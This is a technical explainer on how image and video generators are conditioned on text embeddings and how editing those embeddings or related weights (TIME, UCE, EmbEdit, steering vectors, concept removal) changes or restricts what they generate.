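# Steering image and video generators by editing their conditioning embeddings

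## How a prompt reaches an image or video generator

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are neural networks that produce a picture or a short clip from a written description, the prompt. Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen-Image are widely used examples. A second network, the text encoder, first converts the prompt into a list of vectors, usually one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The generator takes this list, called the conditioning embedding, as input instead of the words themselves. Anyone who runs the generator can edit the vectors before they reach it, which changes the picture. How far these edits can go depends on what the vectors contain and where they enter the generator. The example prompt will be "a smiling man in the snow".

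### From words to vectors

Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, is the simplest case. Its text encoder is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its index in a fixed dictionary. The paper's example prompt has six tokens, to which the tokeniser adds a start marker, an end marker and 69 padding tokens to reach CLIP's fixed length of 77. Each index selects one row of a table. That row is the input word vector, and it is the same for "man" in every prompt. A transformer, a network whose positions exchange information through attention, then processes the 77 vectors together and returns 77 new ones of 768 numbers each. These new vectors, called token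 embeddings, contain 59,136 numbers in total and are all that Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives from the prompt.

Attention lets a token embedding carry information about its neighbours. In every layer, each position adds to its own vector a weighted mix of vectors from other positions. In CLIP, a causal mask stops a position from drawing on anything that comes after it. The embedding of "man" therefore reflects "a smiling" but not the later word "snow", whose own embedding also reflects the smiling man. The end marker comes after all the words, so it can reflect the whole prompt. Yu and colleagues point out that the encoder does not mask the padding, so the 69 padding positions also take up meaning from the words.

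Information about the smile is therefore spread across many of the 77 vectors, and experiments support this. Yu and colleagues masked token embeddings and generated images from the rest. Dropping any single word left the overall content of the picture intact. In *Prompt-Softbox-Prompt*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion with two CLIP encoders. When they masked the word "turtleneck", the model still generated a turtleneck as long as they kept the end marker's embedding.

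The two groups disagree about the other positions. Yu's group found the start marker essential and interpreted the padding as carrying style. Yang's group found that masking the start marker made no difference, that padding held no meaning, and that the end marker held most of the style. Differences between the models probably explain some of this disagreement. Both groups also relied largely on selected pictures, so it is still fairly unclear how much a generator uses each position. It is clearer what the encoder puts in these positions, because under a causal mask the start marker's embedding is identical for every prompt, and unmasked padding almost certainly picks up some information from the words.

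CLIP also yields a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not use it. SDXL feeds it in through a separate input, together with the number of the current generation step. Stable Diffusion 3 does the same with a pooled vector of 2,048 numbers, 768 from one CLIP encoder and 1,280 from another. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) note that the pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the text, so their generator also needs the token embeddings. Yang and colleagues got poor images from SDXL when they used the pooled embedding alone.

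### Denoising and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, developers mix a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the step number $t$ and the conditioning embedding. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise, often over a few dozen steps. Most current systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, as Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A separate decoder then turns the result into pixels.

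Flow matching is the newer formulation, and Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image both use it. In the version that Esser and colleagues chose, a straight line connects picture and noise:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network learns the velocity along this line, $\epsilon - x_0$, and generation follows the predicted velocity backwards from $t=1$ (noise) to $t=0$ (picture). Straight paths tolerate larger steps, so fewer of them suffice. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, write the whole process in one line:

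$$\dot{x}_t = v_\theta(x_t, t, E(p))$$

Here $E(p)$ is the encoder's output for the prompt $p$. The encoder runs once, but the velocity depends on $E(p)$ at every step, from the early ones that settle the layout to the late ones that fill in detail.

### How the embeddings enter

Older generators use cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c$$

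where $\varphi(z_t)$ holds the image features at the current step, one row for each position in the picture, and $c$ holds the token embeddings, one row for each token. The three $W$ matrices are learned weights, and $d$ is the width of the queries and keys. Each image position compares its query with the keys of all 77 tokens, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. Where a face is forming, the weights on "smiling" and "man" might be large; in the background, "snow" might dominate.

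In this formula, a token embedding's key determines where in the picture the token acts, and its value determines what the token contributes there. More weight on one token leaves less for the other 76. Information flows only from text to image, and every cross-attention layer uses the same unaltered $c$.

Stable Diffusion 3 replaced this with joint attention. Its generator is a diffusion transformer, which treats the picture as a sequence of image tokens. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels shrinks by a factor of eight on each side and then falls into patches of two by two, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 image tokens. The generator puts text tokens and image tokens into one sequence and lets all of them attend to all the others. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, split the resulting table of scores into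 four blocks, with $i$ for image and $t$ for text:

$$QK^{T}=\begin{bmatrix} q_i k_i^{T} & q_i k_t^{T}\\ q_t k_i^{T} & q_t k_t^{T}\end{bmatrix}$$

The upper right block plays the role that cross-attention played in older generators, and the upper left block preserves the image's spatial structure. The lower left block, which has no counterpart in older generators, lets the image change the text tokens. The conditioning embedding is therefore only the starting value of the text tokens, which already contain some information about the emerging image after the first layer. This makes it harder to trace the effect of any one token embedding. Shin and colleagues nevertheless found that the upper right block located objects more sharply than cross-attention in SDXL, although the maps grew noisier as models grew larger.

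Some designs merge text and image processing further. The blocks in Stable Diffusion 3 use separate weights for text and image tokens, which interact only in the attention step. Flux.1 has 19 such blocks, followed by 38 in which text and image tokens share weights. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a generator that briefly processes text and image tokens separately, then runs them through a single shared stack.

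### From CLIP to language models

The encoders have changed as much as the generators. Stable Diffusion 3 kept two CLIP encoders and added T5-XXL, a Google text model whose encoder has no causal mask, so each token can reflect words on both sides. The two CLIP outputs, joined side by side, make 2,048 numbers per token. Esser and colleagues padded them with zeros to match T5's 4,096, then placed the CLIP and T5 sequences end to end, which makes 77 + 77 = 154 rows. The configuration that Shin and colleagues studied allows 256 tokens for T5, which makes 333 rows.

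Generators of 2025 and 2026 mostly take their embeddings from general-purpose language models. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator whose encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a frozen 7-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The team chose it over a text-only model because its language and visual representations were already aligned. Its last layer supplies the token embeddings, each a vector of 3,584 numbers. FLUX.2 and HunyuanImage-2.1 also use language-model encoders. In *InGuard*, Alibaba AAIG (2026) tested a safety system on versions of both, as well as on Qwen-Image and Z-Image.

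| Generator | Text encoder | Token embeddings | Way in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 77 × 768 | cross-attention |
| SDXL | two CLIP encoders | 77 × 2,048 | cross-attention; pooled embedding at the side |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL | 154 × 4,096 | joint attention; pooled embedding at the side |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 3,584 numbers per token | joint attention |
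| Z-Image | Qwen3-4B | one vector per token | joint attention, mostly shared weights |

The switch affects work on the embeddings in a few ways. Prompts can be much longer. CLIP stops at 77 tokens, whereas the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a limit of about 1,000. Qwen-Image also places the prompt inside a fixed template, which begins with an instruction to describe the image by colour, quantity, shape, texture and so on. Its encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, is causal like CLIP, so an instruction placed before the prompt affects the embedding of every token in "a smiling man in the snow". Before encoding, Qwen-Image-2.0 also uses a separate language model to expand a short prompt into a detailed one that includes lighting, materials and composition. The description of the man's smile may then be spread over a whole paragraph, in words the user never typed.

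Video generators work the same way, except that their visual tokens cover a span of time as well as an area. *EasyAnimate* (2024) takes its token embeddings from the second-to-last layer of Qwen2-VL and joins them with the video tokens in one sequence. The paper reports that the text vectors often had much larger norms than the video vectors, which made training unstable. Embedding spaces differ in scale as well as in number of dimensions, so a change that is small for one encoder may be large for another.

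### Guidance and negative prompts

A generator that simply follows its conditional prediction tends to follow the prompt loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition with an empty one at random, so that one network learned to predict both with and without it. At each generation step the network then makes both predictions, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation of Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*:

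$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_\emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_\emptyset)\big)$$

Here $e_p$ is the embedding of the prompt, $e_\emptyset$ is the embedding of an empty prompt, and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the empty-prompt term cancels out. Larger values push the picture further towards the prompt but make the results less varied.

A negative prompt replaces the empty one. If $e_{np}$ is the embedding of "beard", using it in place of $e_\emptyset$ moves each step away from what the network would predict for a beard. This is probably the most common way to keep something out of a picture, and it needs no training, but it has a weakness that matters for safety. When the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt coincide, the bracket is zero and the formula returns the negative prompt's prediction, which is the content it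 should avoid. Jain and colleagues found that the gap between the two predictions was consistently smaller for adversarial prompts than for harmless ones. They replaced the first term with the prediction for the empty prompt, so that a vanishing gap leads to a neutral picture.

Many fast generators cannot use the formula. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, explain that when a generator takes very few steps, the two predictions differ so much after the first step that exaggerating the difference produces severe artefacts. Flux-Dev, which takes 25 steps in their tests, also lacks support for this kind of guidance. Chen and colleagues instead apply the exaggeration to the outputs of the attention layers and cap their size, which makes negative prompts work again. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*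 (2026) refines the idea by subtracting only the part of the negative signal that does not overlap with what the prompt asks for.

### Measures

Five measures recur in the experiments on embeddings.

- CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text; higher means a closer match.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the feature statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones; lower is better.
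- LPIPS is a distance between two images, computed from the inner features of an image-recognition network and fitted to human judgements of similarity; identical images score zero.
- DreamSim is also a distance between two images, trained on people's choices of the more similar picture, with more regard to layout, pose and content.
- VQA-based edit success is the share of edited images for which a vision-language model gives the desired answer to a question such as "Is the man smiling?"

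LPIPS and DreamSim can be used to check whether an edit left the background unchanged, but FID cannot, because it describes a whole set of images. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. For example, Esser and colleagues computed FID from CLIP features instead of the usual Inception features, using 1,000 samples per setting. They also report CLIP scores of around 0.25, while Chen and colleagues multiply theirs by 100 and report about 31.

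## What counts as an embedding edit and how it differs from a weight edit

An embedding edit applies a function $T$ to the conditioning embedding after the text encoder produces it and before it enters the generator. If $e$ is the encoder's output for a prompt, the generator receives $T(e)$ instead. Both networks keep their weights, and the next prompt starts from a fresh embedding. A weight edit changes parameters of the generator or the text encoder and lasts until somebody undoes it. Some edits can take either form and give exactly the same picture.

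Most embedding edits combine four operations. The table applies them to a toy token embedding with only two numbers, $e=(3,4)$.

| Operation | Formula | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | $e+\alpha v$ | $v=(1,0)$, $\alpha=2$ | $(5,4)$ |
| Projection | $e-(e\cdot u)\,u$, with $u$ of length 1 | $u=(1,0)$ | $(0,4)$ |
| Replacement | $e'$ | $e'=(1,2)$ | $(1,2)$ |
| Interpolation | $(1-\alpha)e+\alpha e'$ | $e'=(1,2)$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $(2,3)$ |

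Adding a steering vector strengthens or weakens an attribute, such as the smile in "a smiling man in the snow". Projection removes everything the embedding contains along one direction, which makes it attractive for safety. Interpolating between $e$ and $e'$ is the same as adding a multiple of $e'-e$ to $e$, so the operations overlap. The edit $T$ may also treat tokens differently, change during denoising, or act only on certain prompts.

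### Border cases

Rewriting the prompt also changes the conditioning embedding, but it does so before the encoder, so it falls outside the definition. Rewriting can only reach embeddings that some text produces, whereas $T$ can return any vectors of the right shape. Rewriting is still a strong baseline. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested changes such as "a dog" to "a green dog" on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they gave the model the longer prompt, CLIP matched 98% of the pictures to the new description rather than the old one.

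It is clearer to treat a negative prompt as a change to guidance than as an embedding edit. It could be called a replacement edit on the empty prompt's conditioning embedding, but it has no effect at a guidance scale of 1, whereas an edit to the prompt's own embedding still does.

Methods that alter attention maps or inner activations act inside the generator, so they are not embedding edits either. They can make changes that no single $T(e)$ can, such as giving a token more weight in one layer and less in another. Some methods combine the two kinds of edit. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of all three. SAeUron suppresses features in the generator's activations and leaves the conditioning embedding unchanged. SEOT optimises the text embeddings anew for every prompt, which is an embedding edit. SAFREE projects token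 embeddings away from unsafe content, which is an embedding edit, but it also adjusts the denoising process.

Joint attention makes the distinction between embedding edits and activation edits less sharp, because the text tokens change from layer to layer. Adding a vector to the tokens before the first layer is an embedding edit, while adding the same vector before the tenth layer is an activation edit.

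An edited embedding can influence a generator's training without being an input to the generator. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates pictures and learns from their scores. Each picture's score was the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's embedding $z$, both from a CLIP-based reward model. They computed a safety direction $v$ by subtracting the average embedding of unsafe descriptions from that of safe ones. If a prompt's embedding pointed away from this direction ($z\cdot v<0$), they scored its pictures against $z+0.5v$, rescaled to length 1, so pictures that fitted a safer version of the prompt scored higher.

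This is a weight edit, because training changes the generator, which then receives the user's prompt unsteered. On a benchmark of provocative prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. FID on ordinary captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, which the paper attributes mainly to training on synthetic pictures. The abstract also reports that nudity detections fell from 646 to 15, but that was with another variant, for which 33.43% of pictures were still inappropriate. The variant with 18.07% had 31 detections.

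### EmbEdit and the word-vector table

EmbEdit is the weight edit that comes closest to an embedding edit. He, Zhang and Zhao (2025) designed it in *Minimal, Local, and Robust* to change what a model generates by default when a prompt leaves something open, such as a brown bear when the prompt doesn't give a color. It changes one row of the text encoder's table of input word vectors. This is a weight edit because the table is part of the encoder's parameters and the new row stays there. A learned token also occupies a row of this table, but its vector is learned from example images.

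To turn "bear" into "polar bear", EmbEdit computes the encoder's output for both phrases. It then adjusts only the embedding row for "bear", using gradient descent until the mean squared difference between the two outputs falls to a set fraction of its initial value, usually 0.2 or 0.3. Everything else stays frozen. After the edit, the prompt "a cubist painting of bear" produces a polar bear.

The method presupposes that the input word vectors already contain such assumptions before the encoder processes any context. An earlier version of the work, *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024), reports a test of this with 100 typically red and 100 typically yellow objects. A simple classifier predicted the colour from the word vector alone with 90% accuracy. This supports the idea for colour but does not prove that the generator relies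 on the same information.

EmbEdit changes 768 numbers per edit in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2,048 in SDXL and 4,864 in Flux. The two larger counts each cover two text encoders. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 93.18% of pictures matched the new description after an EmbEdit edit, compared with 87.17% for TIME, a weight edit by Orgad and colleagues described in the next part. On Flux, EmbEdit reached 98.12%. Each edit took 0.37 seconds with EmbEdit and 89.75 seconds with ReFACT, which changes other layers of the text encoder.

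He and colleagues say the method has no side effects on prompts without the edited token, which is true because the computation for those prompts does not change. Yet accuracy on related prompts that should have stayed the same fell from 88.56% to 77.09%, almost certainly because some test prompts share a token with the edited phrase. When the group changed "ice cream" to "strawberry ice cream", "a bucket of ice" also turned reddish. Editing a word vector is therefore imprecise when the word has more than one meaning.

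### When the two kinds of edit coincide

In a generator with cross-attention, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, token embeddings enter each layer only through the key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$. Suppose an edit multiplies every token embedding by the same fixed matrix $A$. Then, for either matrix,

$$W(Ae)=(WA)\,e$$

A developer can compute $WA$ once for every key and value matrix $W$, replace the originals with the results and discard $A$. The new generator with the embedding $e$ performs the same calculation as the old one with $Ae$, so it produces the same picture from the same noise.

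In two dimensions, the projection that removes the first axis and an arbitrary weight matrix are

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{bmatrix}$$

Without an edit, $e=(3,4)$ gives $We=(11,13)$. The embedding edit gives $Ae=(0,4)$, and then $W(0,4)=(8,4)$. The weight edit replaces $W$ by

$$WA=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

and applies it to the untouched $(3,4)$, which again gives $(8,4)$.

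Similarly, adding a constant vector $b$ to every token is equivalent to adding a fixed bias $Wb$ to the layer's output, since $W(e+b)=We+Wb$. For the keys, this bias has no effect, because it shifts a given image position's scores for all 77 tokens by the same amount and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The attention weights therefore stay the same, and because they sum to one, every image position receives the same extra term $W_Vb$ from the values. Within a layer, adding one vector to all tokens cannot direct a change to a particular object, so an edit meant for the man's face has to single out some tokens.

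Several common kinds of edit do not fit into fixed matrices:

- **Edits that depend on the prompt.** *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* describes a small linear network that moves prompt embeddings to reduce social bias. A fixed linear map could merge with the key and value matrices. The method also has a detector that looks for potentially biased prompts, and a single matrix $WA$ cannot act on some prompts and spare others that contain the same vectors.
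- **Edits that depend on the token.** A layer applies the same $W_K$ and $W_V$ to all tokens, so it cannot reproduce an edit that changes only the third one.
- **Edits that depend on the denoising step.** A steering vector that acts only after step 10 would need one set of weights before that step and another set after it.

The architecture can also break the equality. Suppose a normalisation layer scales each vector to length 1 before $W$. Projecting $(3,4)$ first gives $(0,4)$, which normalises to $(0,1)$. If the projection is merged into $W$, normalisation comes first and gives $(0.6,0.8)$, which the projection then changes to $(0,0.8)$. The two results have the same direction but different strengths. With joint attention, the equality fails after the first layer because later layers no longer receive $e$. If the generator begins with a linear projection of the token embeddings, a developer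 can still merge $A$ with that one projection.

In SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, neither an edit to the token embeddings nor the matching weight edit changes the pooled embedding, so some information about the smile can still reach the model through the pooled embedding.

### TIME and UCE

Conversely, two well-known weight edits are fixed embedding edits. TIME (Orgad et al.) takes a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses", and pairs the tokens they share. The token embedding of "roses" in the first prompt is a source $c_i$, and its embedding in the second is the destination $c_i^*$. The method drops the token "blue", but attention in the encoder has already added some of the meaning of "blue" to the destination embedding of "roses".

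TIME then looks for a new matrix $W'$ that sends each source to the destination's old output, $Wc_i^*$, while staying close to $W$:

$$\min_{W'}\ \sum_i\|W'c_i-Wc_i^*\|^2+\lambda\|W'-W\|^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method resists change. No training is necessary, because the minimum has an exact formula. Taking $W$ out as a factor gives

$$W'=WA,\qquad A=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_i^*c_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

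Because $W$ does not appear in $A$, the same matrix $A$ works for the keys and values of all 16 cross-attention layers when $\lambda$ is the same throughout. Applying $A$ to the token embeddings would therefore produce the same pictures from the original model.

The formula also explains the side effects. For a single pair of tokens, it reduces to

$$Ae=e+\frac{c\cdot e}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}\,(c^*-c)$$

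TIME in effect adds a steering vector to every token embedding, pointing from source to destination, with a strength that depends on the embedding's overlap with the source. For example, with source $c=(3,4)$, destination $c^*=(0,4)$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the edit moves the source to $(0,4)$, as intended. It leaves the perpendicular vector $(4,-3)$ unchanged, but unintentionally moves $(5,0)$, which overlaps with the source, to $(3.2,0)$.

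In the experiments, an edit took about 0.4 seconds and changed 2.2% of the generator's parameters. The share of pictures that matched the new description rose from 10.5% to 88.1% for the source prompt, and from 12.3% to 69.0% for related prompts, such as "a puppy" when the source prompt was "a dog". Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 68.3% on neighbouring prompts that should not have changed, such as "a cat". A larger $\lambda$ reduces this drop but weakens the edit on related prompts.

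*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces this general resistance with a list of concepts to preserve. For each preserved embedding $c_j$, the method, UCE, adds a term that penalises any change to that embedding's output. The solution again has the form $WA$, with $\sum_j c_jc_j^{\top}$ in place of $\lambda I$ in both brackets. The destination depends on the purpose of the edit. To erase an artist's style, it is a general word such as "art", and to moderate nudity, it is the empty prompt. To reduce bias in "doctor", it is the embedding of "doctor" plus adjustable amounts of several attribute embeddings.

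The list protects other concepts less well as more concepts are erased. After 100 erased artists, the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 30.08, close to the original 31.32. After 500, it was 21.06, and FID had risen from 14.49 to 72.40. The lists can also be too short. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the second bracket has no inverse unless the two lists together supply at least 768 independent vectors. *Empty SPACE* (2026) presents UCE with a third term that guarantees an inverse. The paper's own method makes the edited matrices sparse, so many of their entries are zero. In general, these matrices no longer correspond to a single embedding edit, because one shared $A$ may not produce them all.

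### Programs that write weight edits

TIME and UCE use the same formula for every request. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a language model could do better by writing a new program for each edit. It used 24 edits from TIME's test set. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that proposed up to eight changes to the 32 key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A numerical optimiser, guided mainly by CLIP, then combined at most four of these changes.

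A weight edit can do more than a plain embedding edit, as in the program Astra wrote to turn "a cat" into "a green cat". The program's weight changes have the form $WB$, where $B$ is a matrix computed from text embeddings, but the optimiser sets the amounts for keys and values separately. The generator therefore computes keys as if it had received one edited embedding and values as if it had received another. In principle, this can change what a token contributes without changing where it acts. The program also chooses $B$ so that $Bh=0$ for a set of protected embeddings $h$, including those of the empty prompt, which leaves their keys and values unchanged.

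In the main, preregistered test, Opus wrote a program, received its scores and wrote a second one. The result showed no advantage over a hand-written extension of TIME with the same optimiser. It scored 0.3 points lower on the original prompts, with an interval from −6.2 to +5.9, and 6.0 points lower on related prompts. Astra's first programs did better in an exploratory comparison. In new scenes, 37.7% of their pictures contained the subject and matched the target description, against 27.7% for the hand-written method. This gain remained significant after one correction for the study's 288 comparisons, but not after the strictest one. The unedited model reached 40.4% when given the target prompt.

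Letting Astra revise its programs after seeing their scores raised the CLIP measure by 6.2 points but lowered the share of pictures with the right subject and description by 9.7 points. In one example, a picture still counted as a success on CLIP although the cat had disappeared. Similarly, the hand-written method beat TIME by 26 points on CLIP but showed no detectable gain on the stricter test. EmbEdit's six-point lead over TIME was also measured with CLIP, so it is weak evidence that EmbEdit produces better pictures.

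### Cost, reversal and control

An embedding edit takes little computation if $T$ is simple. Multiplying 77 token embeddings by a 768 × 768 matrix takes about 45 million multiplications, once per prompt, which is negligible beside dozens of passes through the generator. Methods such as SEOT, which optimise the embedding for each prompt, take noticeably longer. A weight edit is computed before generation starts. Kumar, Joly and colleagues measured five seconds of preparation for UCE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, half a second per concept and no delay per picture, although the edit needed 8 GB of extra memory. A SafeDiffusion-R1 training run took about 72 GPU-hours.

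An operator can reverse an embedding edit by no longer applying $T$. Undoing EmbEdit requires only a copy of the old row, while undoing TIME or UCE requires a copy of the old matrices, or the inverse of $A$ if there is one. A projection has no inverse because it sends different inputs, such as $(3,4)$ and $(-7,4)$, to the same output, $(0,4)$. Weight edits also accumulate. When He and colleagues applied TIME repeatedly to one model, the model eventually produced only noise, whereas EmbEdit still worked after 70 edits. An operator can also choose a different combination of embedding edits for every request.

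Embedding edits and weight edits differ most in who can remove them. Users can remove neither kind if a company runs the generator on its own servers, but people who run it on their own computers can leave out an embedding edit, just as they can disable the safety filters that Gandikota and colleagues discuss. A developer who wants a fixed linear edit to stay in a released cross-attention model can merge it into the weights, which reduces picture quality no more than the edit itself does.

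Kumar, Joly and colleagues take this approach further with BLOCK. Their method replaces a layer between the text encoder and the main generator with one trained to imitate it, then permanently redirects the features that represent an unwanted concept. The change acts almost exactly where an embedding edit would, but it is part of the model. Anyone with a copy of the original layer can undo the change by putting that layer back, so the researchers' claim that it is impossible to remove, even with full access to the weights, is too strong. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1-dev are already public. The protection is much more useful for a model whose unedited version has never left the developer.

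## Changing an attribute by moving along a direction

Prompts give only coarse control over the degree of an attribute. A user can ask for "a slightly smiling man", but no wording reliably produces a smile halfway between neutral and broad. A steering vector gives finer control because its direction represents the attribute and the edit strength can be any number. The method Ekin and Gandelsman published in March 2026 is a good example to work through step by step because it requires no training and changes only the conditioning embedding.

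### From prompt pairs to a steering vector

GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, first writes 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in the attribute, such as "a portrait of a happy person" and "a portrait of a sad person". The pairs cover many subjects if the attribute is a style that can apply to anything, but only one kind of subject if the attribute is specific to that kind, as ripeness is to fruit.

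The generator's text encoder turns both sentences into token embeddings. In each sentence, the method averages the embeddings of the tokens that express the attribute, here "happy" or "sad", and ignores the rest. If $S_i^+$ and $S_i^-$ are these tokens in the two sentences of pair $i$, the averages are

$$\bar e_i^{\,\pm}=\frac{1}{|S_i^{\pm}|}\sum_{j\in S_i^{\pm}}E(p_i^{\pm})_j$$

The method then takes the mean over all $K$ pairs, subtracts the negative mean from the positive one and rescales the result to length 1:

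$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bar e_i^{\,+}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bar e_i^{\,-},\qquad d=\frac{s}{\|s\|}$$

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the mean is $(4,6)$ for "happy" and $(1,2)$ for "sad". The difference $s=(3,4)$ has length 5, and dividing by that length gives $d=(0.6,0.8)$. An edit strength of 10 moves a token embedding by $(6,8)$. Because of the rescaling, a given strength moves embeddings the same distance for every attribute, but the visible change may be large for one attribute and small for another.

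Averaging cancels whatever varies at random between the pairs, but it keeps anything that changes together with the attribute. Suppose that old age adds a vector $a$ to an embedding, that being male adds $g$, and that the two do not interact. If men make up a share $m_{\text{old}}$ of the old examples and $m_{\text{young}}$ of the young ones, then

$$s=a+(m_{\text{old}}-m_{\text{young}})\,g$$

Pairs that always contrast an old man with a young woman give $a+g$, which changes both age and gender. If 90% of the old people and 50% of the young people are men, the vector still contains $0.4g$. Ekin and Gandelsman show that a direction from pairs in which the old people were mostly men changed gender along with age. Pairs that used "person" instead of gendered words gave a direction with less effect on gender. They show only a few pictures and don't report how often either direction changed gender.

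The pairs themselves have to be balanced, because averaging only over "old" and "young" is not enough to solve the problem. FLUX.dev, the main generator in these tests, uses T5, whose token embeddings reflect words on both sides, so "old" in "an old man" carries some information about the man. Smaller language models tended to write repetitive pairs, which weakened the balancing, so the method uses GPT-4.1-mini.

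Balanced pairs also do not remove associations the generator has learned. In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of direction to give a woman a beard, and the woman turned into a man. They suspect that the base model does not separate having a beard from being a man.

### Which tokens to move

To apply the vector, the method adds $\alpha d$ to some of the prompt's token embeddings, where $\alpha$ is the edit strength. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, chooses the tokens by fixed rules. If a word in the prompt already describes the attribute, the method edits that word, and otherwise it edits the subject. For example, it edits "smiling" to widen the smile in "a smiling man in the snow", and "man" to add a smile to "a man in the snow". The rules for scene-wide changes such as winter are less clear. The paper's text describes editing the main subject, but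 the language model is instructed to select every content word, such as "woman" and "park" in "a woman in a park".

Ekin and Gandelsman compared three choices on FLUX.dev. They measured edit success by how much a vision-language model's score for the presence of the attribute rose, and used DreamSim to measure the distance from the unedited picture.

| Tokens moved | Edit success | DreamSim distance |
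| --- | --- | --- |
| First token only | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Selected tokens | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| All tokens | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The first token is often just "a", and moving it did little. Moving all tokens raised edit success by 0.06 compared with moving only the selected ones, but the picture changed 70% more. A vector computed from adjectives also works on nouns, which is a bit surprising. The generator has probably learned to use attribute information in noun embeddings too, since a noun's embedding also reflects the adjectives before it.

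A strong edit in the early steps can rearrange the scene, because those steps settle the layout. For local edits such as a smile, Ekin and Gandelsman therefore increase the strength in proportion to the step number, from almost zero at the first step to $\alpha$ at the last. For scene-wide edits, they use the full strength at every step.

### How far to move

An edit that is too weak makes no visible difference, and one that is too strong changes things it should leave alone. In one example, adding a moderate amount of a "cartoon" vector restyled the picture, but adding a large amount altered what it depicted. Ekin and Gandelsman call the effect of too strong an edit oversteering, and search for a safe range of strengths separately for each prompt.

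The search first sets its upper limit to the largest inner product between $s$ and the embedding of a positive example from the prompt pairs. It doubles this limit as long as the picture stays reasonably close to the original, in practice at most three times. Then it generates pictures at four strengths between zero and the limit and measures the DreamSim distance between neighbours. It moves each inner strength towards the neighbour whose picture differs more. For instance, if the distance is 0.05 between strengths 0 and 10 and 0.25 between strengths 10 and 20, the middle strength moves up from 10. Where the distance between neighbours is too large, the search adds a strength, up to ten in total. Finally, it discards every strength whose picture is too close to the original or too far from it. On FLUX.dev, the allowed distances are 0.05 to 0.15 for local edits and 0.15 to 0.30 for changes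 of scene or style.

The search takes about 26 seconds and 14 pictures per prompt, compared with 3 seconds for a single picture. Computing the vector takes about another 70 seconds, but only once per attribute. Each prompt gets its own range, so an edit strength of 20 may be mild for one prompt and excessive for another.

The allowed distances also partly determine the results. Local edits ended up at an average distance of 0.16 and scene-wide edits at 0.32, both close to the upper limits, so we can learn little from these averages about how precise the vectors are. DreamSim does not distinguish a wanted change from an unwanted one of the same size, so a picture in which the man smiles and one in which he wears a different coat could both pass the test.

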